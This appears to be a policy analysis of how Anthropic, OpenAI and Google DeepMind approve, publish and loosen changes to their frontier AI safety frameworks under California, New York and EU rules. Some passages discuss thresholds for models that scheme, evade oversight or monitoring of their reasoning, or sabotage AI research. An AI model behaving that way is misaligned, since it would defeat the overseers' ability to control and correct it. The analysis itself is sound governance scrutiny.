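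OpenAI's own policy would then no longer require its High safeguards, but the governance framework would still require the company to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level. California could sue if it didn't. The governance framework would keep the old threshold, but it might not keep the protections that used to come with it, because it promises "appropriate" safeguards without tying a specific set to Tier 2. That would also make a breach difficult to prove.

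Some promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the requirement to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could delete that requirement without amending the governance framework, so that framework's amendment rule would not require it to show the directors the change or publish its reasons. The EU Code would still restrict OpenAI, because it allows development to continue only if the risk is acceptable.

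The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor is less careful, but the governance framework has no such exception. If OpenAI used the exception, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the governance framework. Changing only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, may therefore give the company less freedom than it appears to.

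If OpenAI loosened only the governance framework, it would have to publish its reasons, and the stricter Preparedness Framework would remain company policy. But OpenAI might no longer risk a fine for breaking the stricter rule. A regulator could dispute this, because New York defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework could fit that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The regulator could also cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

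OpenAI promises to keep the governance framework up to date with its policies and procedures under the California Act and the EU Code, so the governance framework and the Preparedness Framework should not differ for long. The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will test that promise. The top level for cyberattacks in the governance framework closely follows the Critical threshold that OpenAI's Astra model met in September. If OpenAI redefines Critical, it will have to either amend the governance framework, giving reasons and presenting the change to directors, or explain why it uses two definitions. The July break-in at Hugging Face may also have required an early assessment under the Code, which lists serious incidents as a possible reason to act before the full 12 months have passed.

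### Anthropic's and Google's compliance documents

Anthropic also has two documents, the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework. It released the latter on 19 December 2025, the first from a major AI company under the California Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that it would serve as the company's compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. The announcement describes the risks and safeguards the new framework covers but not who approves changes to it. Changes to the RSP require the board's approval and the Trust's advice, but Anthropic did not indicate whether changes to the compliance framework do too.

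In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the Act for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grows. Two months later, it dropped the RSP's central promise and published its reasons. But Anthropic had classed the RSP as voluntary, so if the promise was not also in the compliance framework, the Act's publication duty probably did not apply to this change, the most important Anthropic has made to its safety commitments.

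*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary written by a GovAI member in a personal capacity, notes that Google has a single document for its legal and voluntary commitments. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. With one document, a company cannot relax a voluntary promise without also changing its legal framework. But every promise in the document may become enforceable, which could lead the company to promise less.

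Google's amendment rule requires a review at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the updated version. Google DeepMind does not name these bodies or state that they must approve the text. Its changelog for version 3.1 lists six changes but explains the purpose of only one, the stronger security standard. Other parts of the framework explain the new warning levels, and Google may have given regulators its reasons for the changes separately.

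Unclear authority is a wider problem. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked "clear decision authority".

### Publishing reasons compared with internal approval

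Publishing the reasons for a framework change lets people with no stake in the company's success read them. Internal approval usually happens in private, but only an approver can stop a change before it takes effect.

Anthropic's voluntary changelogs give some idea of how well publication works. Anthropic kept the weaker insider standard despite criticism, but reworded unclear passages in April 2026 after readers pointed them out. Criticism seems to have helped most where the company had little reason to resist it. Published reasons can also be incomplete, as they were when Anthropic dropped its deadline for defining ASL-4.

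Enforcement offers fewer lessons, partly because the rules are so new. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in and the company's safeguards, so it may not clarify what counts as a material modification or an adequate justification. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. It would probably make a company publish a document, but not keep an expensive safeguard that it could lawfully remove by amending its framework.

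Publication seems better than approval at discouraging changes a company would be embarrassed to explain, but worse at stopping changes it is willing to defend. Neither has much effect if the approver agrees with management and the public has no power to object. The two would work better together if the published reasons named the body that approved the change, gave the date and recorded any objections, which none of the three regimes requires.

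The AI Office may be able to learn some of it anyway. Companies that sign the Code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and provide evidence of them on request. The office could ask OpenAI when the committee saw an update and how the committee responded. The office would still have no power under the Code to approve the update, and OpenAI's answers might never become public.

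## Google's internal councils and the Frontier Safety Framework

No version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives anyone the power to approve changes to it. Google published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and only version 2.0 names the company's councils. It gives them other jobs, such as approving plans for particular models and checking whether staff carry out the framework.

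### The councils

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg leads, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which judges research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for developing AI (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, 2025). In April 2025, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

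Version 2.0 of the framework also mentions a Google Trust & Compliance Council. Its name suggests it covers the whole company, but the framework does not describe its members or duties.

All three appear to be management bodies. The known leaders are senior employees, and Google DeepMind calls the Responsibility and Safety Council an "internal review group". In describing the councils, Google DeepMind does not explain who appoints the members, how long they serve or whether an executive could remove a member who kept objecting. OpenAI discloses more about its Safety Advisory Group.

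### Who does what in each version

A council could approve the safeguards for a particular model under a safety framework, check whether staff follow the framework, or approve changes to its text.

| Version | Approving safeguards for a model | Checking that staff follow the framework | Approving changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
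| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Bodies "such as" the three councils | AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | "The appropriate governance function" | Unnamed bodies review a yearly assessment | Unnamed bodies review the new version |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | "The appropriate governance function" | Same as 3.0 | Same as 3.0 |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) committed Google only to reviewing the framework periodically and publishing substantive revisions "as appropriate". In the announcement, Dragan and colleagues gave the job of refining the framework to the Frontier Safety Team, the researchers who had coordinated its drafting. That made the team responsible for proposing changes but did not specify who would decide on them.

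Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was much more specific about models. When a model's test results reached an alert threshold, set to give warning before the model became dangerous, staff had to write a response plan. The plan had to be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies", with the three councils as examples. The AGI Safety Council would also "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". Because the list of councils began with "such as" and used "and/or" before the last one, approval by one council, or by another body, would still have been enough.

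If a model crossed the threshold itself, staff also had to write a safety case, a structured argument that they had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google could not make the model generally available until a governance body accepted that argument.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer names the councils or requires anyone to approve response plans. It still requires safety cases, but they are now judged by a "governance function", which could be a department or a single manager. For model releases, that function is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum.

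Version 3.0 was the first to give anyone a role in changing the framework. Under this version, the updated framework "will be reviewed by the appropriate corporate governance bodies", together with an assessment of whether it is suitable and whether staff have followed it. Legal requirements may have prompted this clause, since it resembles the yearly assessment in the EU's Code of Practice and version 3.0 also used the EU's term "systemic risk".

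It is unclear whether "reviewed" includes the power to refuse. Version 2.0 required governance bodies to review *and approve* response plans, which suggests that Google distinguished between the two. But when Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it wrote that a governance body "reviews" each safety case and that release follows only if that body approves, so Google sometimes uses the word for a process that includes approval. The rule also does not require the review to happen before the new text takes effect.

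The governance section in version 3.1 does not identify who approves changes to the framework. Google's changelog lists the section as an addition, but version 2.0 had a "Governance and accountability" section that named the councils and so at least partly showed who made which decisions. Google DeepMind dropped that section in version 3.0. The new section, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), is a single paragraph. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI member, calls the section thin because it leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree.

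### What changed in version 2.0

Google's revisions tightened some rules and loosened others, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did. The table classifies the main revisions by how they changed what Google has to do.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Safety cases for all models that cross a misuse threshold | Tightening |
| 2.0 | A recommended security level for each misuse threshold | Tightening |
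| 2.0 | First measures against models that undermine human control | Tightening |
| 2.0 | No target for how often to test | Loosening |
| 2.0 | No thresholds for self-sustaining models or expert-made biological weapons | Loosening |
| 3.0 | A threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Safety cases for large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | Tightening |
| 3.0 | No mention of putting a model on hold | Loosening |
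| 3.0 | Similar models' weaker security can justify weaker security at Google | Loosening |
| 3.1 | Earlier warning levels, with their own risk assessments | Tightening |
| 3.1 | Stronger security recommended for misuse risks | Tightening |
| 3.1 | No separate level for models that can evade monitoring | Loosening |
| 3.1 | A yearly review replaces a yearly update | Loosening |

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 1.0 described several grades of security but did not specify which one Google would apply to a model that crossed a given threshold. Version 2.0 linked the two using a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 4 protects against state-level attackers. It recommended security level 2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

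But these are recommendations to the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, argued that one company's security has much less social value if others do not match it. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later when it divided its policy into plans for itself and recommendations for the industry.

The announcement highlighted the security levels, the safety cases and the new approach to deceptive models, but did not mention that Google had deleted two thresholds. One covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The other covered a model that could significantly help a trained expert develop new biological threats. Version 2.0 kept a weapons threshold only for models that help people with few resources.

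Google may have had good reasons for removing the thresholds. The new levels for deceptive models cover some of the danger from models acting on their own, and the company had said from the start that it expected its thresholds to change. But version 3.1 has no separate threshold for help with new weapons, while Anthropic and OpenAI both kept theirs. An approver might have asked for an explanation, and a changelog would have shown readers that the thresholds were gone.

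Google also stopped specifying how often it would test its models. Under version 1.0, it aimed to test them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model after its main training run. In version 2.0, Google says only that it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". Anthropic had relaxed its testing schedule four months earlier, but kept a maximum interval.

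### From "would" to "may" to nothing

Over two revisions, Google loosened its promise to hold back a dangerous model. Under version 1.0 of the framework, if a model reached the testing threshold before safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 contains neither sentence.

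Google dropped a conditional promise over two revisions, and only a reviewer comparing version 3.0 with version 1.0 would have seen it disappear. Version 2.0 changed a verb, and version 3.0 removed an option that Google was free to use anyway. An approver is supposed to catch this kind of gradual loosening, though the original promise was weaker than it first appears because Google could always choose extra testing instead.

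Under version 3.0, Google still may not deploy a model that has crossed a threshold until the governance function accepts its safety case. The rules for development changed more. Safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not further development". Google must also judge its security adequate for development to continue, but the framework no longer describes what happens if it is inadequate.

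Version 3.0 also changed how Google takes account of other companies. Under version 2.0, Google could lower its recommended security for a model that was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under version 3.0, it was enough that similar public models had weaker security. For example, if a competitor had released a model with the same ability to help hackers and guarded its weights poorly, Google could lower its own security without having to consider whether that model had already contributed to severe harm.

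This argument has some logic, since thieves who can easily steal one model gain little from stealing another. But Google's framework requires no special approval for it, while at Anthropic both the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter. Google added a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also explained that Google would now require safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that greatly accelerate AI research. Such a model could do harm without being released to customers, for instance by sabotaging the research it was meant to help with.

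The threshold for these research models became vaguer. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and it compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". Google therefore no longer has to count a model that could double the pace but has not yet done so. Anthropic made the opposite change in April 2026, when it allowed a forecast to count toward its threshold.

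Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models had automated some parts of that research. Google may well be right, but the framework gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much acceleration Google would consider significant.

### What changed in version 3.1

Version 3.1 mostly tightens the framework. Its Tracked Capability Levels are lower thresholds for models that could cause "significant" harm short of the "severe" harm that the critical levels cover. For example, a model that could help a poorly funded group carry out a chemical attack with significant but not severe consequences crossed no threshold under version 3.0, so Google would have deemed its risk acceptable. Under version 3.1, staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance function must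 accept that risk before release.

The GovAI member welcomed the new levels but pointed out that the framework does not define the boundary between significant and severe harm. Whoever sets that boundary decides whether a model needs a full safety case, and can change the boundary without amending the framework.

Google also raised its recommended security for misuse risks to Security Level 2+. The additions might include dedicated insider-threat teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic had moved the other way eleven months earlier, when it excluded many insiders from the threats its own security standard covers. Google can still accept security below Level 2+ if it matches what others apply to similar models.

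The treatment of misalignment is harder to classify. Version 3.0 had two critical levels, both "illustrative only", for models that might undermine human control. A model reached the lower level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out its undermining human control. It reached the upper level if monitoring its reasoning was no longer enough to rule this out. Version 3.1 improved on this by making the lower level a tracked level, for which Google must carry out regular risk assessments.

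Google dropped the upper level without recording the change in its changelog, which does note that misalignment and AI research were merged into one risk area. A model that could defeat monitoring would still count as having reached the tracked level, and Google might treat it more strictly. But the framework no longer singles out that more dangerous stage, which version 3.0 had described as a subject of active research.

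Version 3.1 also made it easier to change the alert thresholds. If a model reaches one but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, their response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". This can be sensible because an alert that triggers too early wastes effort. But in a similar situation, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required an amendment, and therefore the board's approval, before training could continue. Google's framework no longer requires approval of response plans, so nobody outside the team has to approve the new threshold.

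Google also changed one word in its amendment rule and did not list the change in the changelog. In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only a yearly review, which may find that nothing needs changing. That seems reasonable, since a company should not have to change a good rule just to meet a schedule.

Version 3.1 was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's website in late July 2026. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon still used the tracked levels.

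### Whether the councils took part in a revision

The best evidence comes from the credits for version 2.0, which list five people who developed the update and nine who led the work, including King and Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive. Ibrahim and Legg appear in a longer list of people who made substantial contributions. The heads of both Google DeepMind councils therefore had some part in the text.

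This is more than Anthropic or OpenAI has disclosed about its board's work on most revisions. But the credits list people rather than councils, and they do not show whether either council met to discuss the draft, asked for changes or voted. Legg could have sent comments as the laboratory's chief AGI scientist without putting the draft to his council.

King's involvement was the most consistent. She co-wrote the announcements of versions 1.0 and 3.0 and helped lead the work on version 2.0. If the Responsibility and Safety Council helps review the framework, then King, as one of its chairs, has been reviewing a text she helped to produce. She would know it better than almost anyone but would be less likely than an outsider to question its basic assumptions.

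Less public information exists about the approval of the later versions. The announcement of version 3.0 credits "lessons learned" from earlier versions and work with outside experts, but doesn't name anyone who approved the text. Google didn't announce version 3.1 separately. It added two short paragraphs to the September 2025 post, which describe the new levels and the fuller account of risk management but don't mention approval. There is no public record of a meeting date, a vote or a council's advice for any of the four versions.

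Version 3.0 should have been the first to go through the new review by governance bodies, if Google applied the rule to the text that introduced it. Version 3.1 certainly fell under the rule. Google could show that it complied by naming the bodies and the date they finished their review, without revealing their discussions.

### Alphabet's board

The current framework does not mention the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or any of its committees, but the phrase "appropriate corporate governance bodies" is broad enough to include them. The GovAI commentary notes that version 3.1 refers to Google where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind, so the reviewers may be above the laboratory in the corporate hierarchy.

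Some of Alphabet's directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, which is the clearest link between directors and AI risk. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the council as offering "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on AGI's long-term opportunities and risks. The council's subjects include technical safety and security, but also scientific "moonshots", spreading the benefits of AI and agreeing on national and international standards.

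A council with such a broad remit might discuss whether Google should ever promise to pause development, but it is less likely to notice that a threshold no longer includes the example of a doubled pace. The council only advises, so directors who disliked version 3.1 of the framework would have had to raise it with the full board.

Alphabet's board could demand a different framework at any time. But Google's framework includes no procedure for a director to question an amendment, whereas OpenAI's sets out how its directors can intervene. Google may have such a procedure in internal documents, since it promises escalation procedures without describing them.

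### Expert councils and their independence

Internal councils have an advantage in technical knowledge. Legg has worked on advanced AI for many years, and his council can judge whether a model that evades monitoring needs its own threshold. Anthropic's trustees would probably need help to answer that question. Council members can also look at unreleased models and confidential test results without long negotiations over access.

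They can also act quickly, but that is a weak reason to leave amendments to management. Google has published a new version only every seven to nine months, and Anthropic has amended its policy more often than that, with its board's consent.

The main objection is that council members answer to the executives whose plans they review. Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, helped run the laboratory while co-chairing a group that judged its projects. A council member who opposed a weaker threshold might have to argue against a superior who wanted to release a model. The member might win, especially with support from colleagues who understood the risk, but could not rely on the framework, because it does not require the council's consent.

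People can also misjudge their own work without any pressure from above. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. They warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety cases that developers write themselves, and found new concerns that materially affected the scope of this one. Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument that outsiders could check. The review shows that a capable team can overlook problems that outsiders find. It does not show that a council missed them, since there is no sign that one reviewed the safety case.

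These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work. An expert council could examine an amendment in detail and write an opinion, and directors who do not run the laboratory could then decide whether to approve it. The directors would get advice they could not produce themselves, and the experts would have someone to appeal to if executives ignored them. Google already has specialists on its councils and directors on the AGI Futures Council, but its framework does not connect them in this way.

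On 5 August 2026, Google announced changes at Google DeepMind that affected the executives above the councils (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Hassabis moved from chief executive to a more strategic role as chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over leadership of the work. The newspaper linked the move to delays, departures and pressure to deliver results faster. A new leader under that pressure could be either more or less willing than Hassabis to listen to a cautious council.

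Later that month, Google was preparing to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move would bring them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported concerns about the team's access.

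Moving reviewers out of the laboratory could make them more independent of the people building the models, but global affairs has its own reasons to prefer a flexible framework, since it deals with the governments that might enforce one. The team could also lose early access to test results, one of the main advantages of internal review. It is unclear whether the Responsibility and Safety Council moved with the team, or whether King still co-chairs it. Because version 3.1 names no council, Google could reorganise, merge or abolish any of them without amending the framework.

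## Whether approval delayed or altered any revision

There is no clear public case of a board, trust or council refusing, delaying or rewriting a change to any of the three companies' safety frameworks. But the companies disclose so little about how they approve changes that this is weak evidence of what happens in private. The dates, a few remarks by staff and research on ordinary boards help narrow the possibilities.

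### Signs that approval had an effect

If approval mattered, outsiders might see one of five signs:

- Management withdraws a proposal because the approver opposes it.
- The text changes between the draft the approver receives and the version the company adopts.
- A director or trustee dissents on the record.
- Someone involved attributes a delay to the approver.
- The approver gains a new power, perhaps in return for its consent.

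In the table, "no public evidence" means outsiders cannot tell either way. "Evidence of no effect" means something in the record counts against the sign. The last column is easier to fill in than the others because anyone can check the published texts for new powers, although the texts do not show who asked for them. OpenAI and Google do not require anyone outside management to approve changes, so their rows cover the bodies that oversee or review changes.

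| Revision | Proposal withdrawn | Draft altered | Dissent | Delay | New power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect: the board lost its say over tests |
| Anthropic 2.1 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect |
| Anthropic 2.2 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect |
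| Anthropic 3.0 | No public evidence | Some evidence of no effect at the final vote | Evidence of no effect: unanimous vote | No public evidence | Board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.1 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no long delay | Evidence of no effect |
| Anthropic 3.2 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Trust can request reviews and must approve reviewers |
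| Anthropic 3.3 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect |
| Anthropic 3.4 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Committee has a right to information, but not the approval role planned in 2024 |
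| Google 2.0 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Councils can approve response plans |
| Google 3.0 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Mixed: unnamed bodies review new versions, but nobody has to approve response plans |
| Google 3.1 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Evidence of no effect |

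The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy left the most evidence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* repeats *Time* magazine's report that Dario Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously. By the time the board voted, staff had been reading a nearly final draft for months. Anthropic dates one goal in the accompanying Roadmap to 19 February, five days before the policy took effect. The final vote therefore probably changed little, though directors may have influenced the text earlier.

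Trustees do not vote on amendments, so a trustee who objected strongly might resign instead. Two of the founding trustees, Bahl and Robinson, left in January 2026, about a month before the rewrite. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January, it praised them and mentioned no disagreement. Trustees serve one-year terms, so departures are not surprising. The timing matters more for Cuéllar, their successor. The rewrite took effect 34 days after the announcement, so he probably had only a few weeks as a trustee to study a policy that staff had been working on for a year.

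In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led that work, addressed the question of what commitments are worth if Anthropic can revise them at any time. He said the change had been "a very long and effortful process", and wrote elsewhere that he wished it had been much faster. He did not attribute any of the delay to the board or the Trust. He may not have felt free to describe the board's discussions, but if the directors had been a major obstacle, saying so would have strengthened his answer.

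Version 3.2 is the revision an approver is most likely to have influenced, because it gave the Trust new powers while the Trust's directors made up a majority of the board. However, nobody has disclosed who asked for those powers.

### What the dates show

| Company | Days between successive versions | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 | Board |
| OpenAI | 484 | Chief executive or delegate |
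| Google | 263, 230, 207 | Not stated |

These intervals alone cannot show whether approval delayed a revision. Each may include months when nobody proposed anything, weeks of drafting and only a few days when directors had the text. The 392 days before version 2.0 could have ended with a long board debate or a quick vote.

Work on different versions can also overlap. The February 2026 rewrite took about a year, although only 286 days separate versions 2.2 and 3.0.

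Short intervals between versions are more informative because they can set an upper limit on how long approval took. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers of version 3.0 had said were unclear. Readers could not have commented before version 3.0 came out on 24 February, so drafting the clarifications, consulting the Trust and getting the board's approval took at most 37 days in total. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 each followed within 27 days, but staff may have started drafting them before the previous version was out.

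The board approved four amendments in 134 days, and may have approved some of them without meeting. Delaware law normally allows this only if every director consents in writing, so all the directors would have agreed to those amendments. Whether or not the board met, management can get its consent for a modest change in a few weeks, which is not surprising if the changes were sensible.

Approval requirements also do not appear to determine how often the companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic requires its board's consent, yet its median interval between revisions is about 44 days, compared with 230 days for Google. At OpenAI, Sam Altman can approve a change without the directors, but the company has published only one revision, and almost 20 months later its rewrite was still unfinished.

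Anthropic's revisions have slowed too. The company still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, 147 days after that version took effect, even though it had declared its automated-research threshold met in November. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody had proposed another amendment or the directors were holding one up.

### Why no resistance is visible

Approvers may have agreed with the changes, executives may have adjusted their proposals beforehand to win consent, or approval may have been a formality.

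The directors may plausibly have approved the February rewrite because they agreed with it. Even some of the rewrite's harshest critics thought the old policy was unworkable, and two of the six directors who voted for the rewrite run the company. Williams and Freund came round to it after studying it more closely, and a careful director could have done the same. But agreement explains less well why the directors accepted details that the chief author himself wanted to improve, such as the high threshold for outside review. A director who noticed that problem would have had to decide that fixing it could wait.

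There is some evidence that expected scrutiny affects what staff propose. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wanted to explain in writing to the board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky worked on that document and found that gathering the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that when colleagues later considered changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that would raise the risk but did not completely prevent them.

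This example concerns safeguards rather than the policy's wording, and the audience included the public, but it shows how a board could influence a proposal without rejecting it. Karnofsky also received many questions from people who saw previews of the rewrite. If any came from directors or trustees, he could have changed the draft before the formal vote.

Version 2.2 offers the strongest case that approval was a formality. Anthropic called it a minor revision, although under it the security standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. The board may have discussed the change at length, but a director who relied on management's summary would have had little reason to do so.

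Research on other companies suggests that even active boards rarely refuse management's proposals openly. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines detailed minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Directors disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues, and management gave them just one option on 99% of issues. But they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took the initiative on about the same share. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these two things or voted differently from the chief executive.

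If Anthropic's board had the same 2.5% chance of opposing each amendment, independently of the others, it would have an 82% chance of opposing none of the eight. So the lack of a known refusal is about what one would expect from an ordinary board. It is stronger evidence against a demanding board, since one that refused one proposal in five would approve all eight only about 17% of the time. These figures are rough, since most board business is more routine than a safety policy and Anthropic might not disclose a refusal.

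The Israeli study also suggests that directors' questions are a better sign of an active board than their refusals to approve proposals. None of the three companies has disclosed any questions its directors asked about amendments to its safety framework. Internal records could help tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | What minutes would probably show | What drafts and messages would probably show |
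|---|---|---|
| The approvers agreed | Detailed questions, then votes in favour | Few changes after the directors respond |
| Executives adjusted beforehand | Little argument, because management had already removed contested points | Looser early drafts and notes on what directors or trustees would accept |
| Approval was a formality | Few questions, or consent without a meeting | Papers sent to directors shortly before the vote |

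Some of this evidence could become available. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its policy's main procedures, and that reviewer could confirm that the board voted and that the company consulted the trustees. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might bring out records of what its directors knew about the Preparedness Framework.

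On current evidence, the approvers seem most likely to have agreed with the February rewrite, perhaps after some adjustments. For most of the smaller amendments, there is too little evidence to tell whether they agreed or whether approval was a formality. There is no public example of approval protecting a safeguard that management wanted to remove.

### A late amendment at each company

To illustrate how the companies' rules would work under deadline pressure, suppose a company's security standard requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights. On 1 March, two weeks before a launch, staff realise that the system for enforcing this will not be ready. Management wants to require only one employee's approval instead.

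At Anthropic, the board would have to approve the amendment after consulting the Trust, so a majority of directors could stop it. Both bodies would learn of the change before it took effect, though perhaps only a day before. Anthropic would have to publish the new text by the time the company relied on it, and would probably mention the change again in its next Risk Report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

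However, management might not need an amendment. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust over time but says that "specifics may change". The Responsible Scaling Officer could decide that one approval with better monitoring is as robust as two. If Anthropic had described the two-person rule only in a Risk Report, it could also depart from the rule and disclose this in another report up to six months later. It would have to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change did not significantly increase the risk, but the board would not have to vote.

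At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate could adopt the change on 1 March. The board could later reverse it. The Safety and Security Committee could delay the launch if it learned of the change within the two weeks. The rule for amending the Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to publish anything. If OpenAI also had to make a material update to its governance framework, California would require it to publish the new text by 31 March, 16 days after the launch.

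Google might not need to amend its framework either, because its security levels are recommendations, and it can accept weaker security if similar models also have weaker security. If Google did change the text, unnamed governance bodies would review the new version, possibly after it took effect. If a model had crossed a critical threshold, Google's "governance function" could also block its launch by rejecting the safety case.

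| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the amendment beforehand | Board | Chief executive or delegate | Not stated |
| Who outside management would have to know beforehand | Board and Trust | Nobody | Nobody named |
| When the public would see an amended text | By the day it takes effect | By 31 March, if it is a material change to the governance framework | By 31 March, if it is material |

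European regulators could learn of the change before the public does. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of approving it. In this example, that deadline would fall about a week before the launch. The requirement applies only if the company treats the change as a framework update.

Anthropic's rule is the strongest of the three in this example because it guarantees that directors and the public see an amendment before the company relies on it. All three companies could avoid their amendment rules by treating the change as a matter of practice or interpretation. A company could reduce this problem by writing its most important safeguards into the framework, though it would then have to amend the framework more often.

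### Proposals for stronger rules

Most published criticism is about what the frameworks require, and less is about how companies can change them. Several suggestions are still relevant to the amendment rule.

One option is to make changes harder just before a launch or another event that would trigger the old rule. Mowshowitz wanted a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and a notice period would be one way to set it. If Anthropic had needed to give 30 days' notice of version 2.2, it would have had to publish the text by 14 April 2025 to use it from 14 May. Critics would have had 38 days to examine it before the release of Claude Opus 4, instead of eight.

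A notice period would also keep bad rules in force longer. Another month of Anthropic's old policy would have prolonged the distortions that Karnofsky wanted to end. But he also says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wants "some friction" when the company revises its policy, though less than he faced with the rewrite. A notice period that applied only to loosening the policy, with an exception for emergencies, might provide about the right amount of friction.

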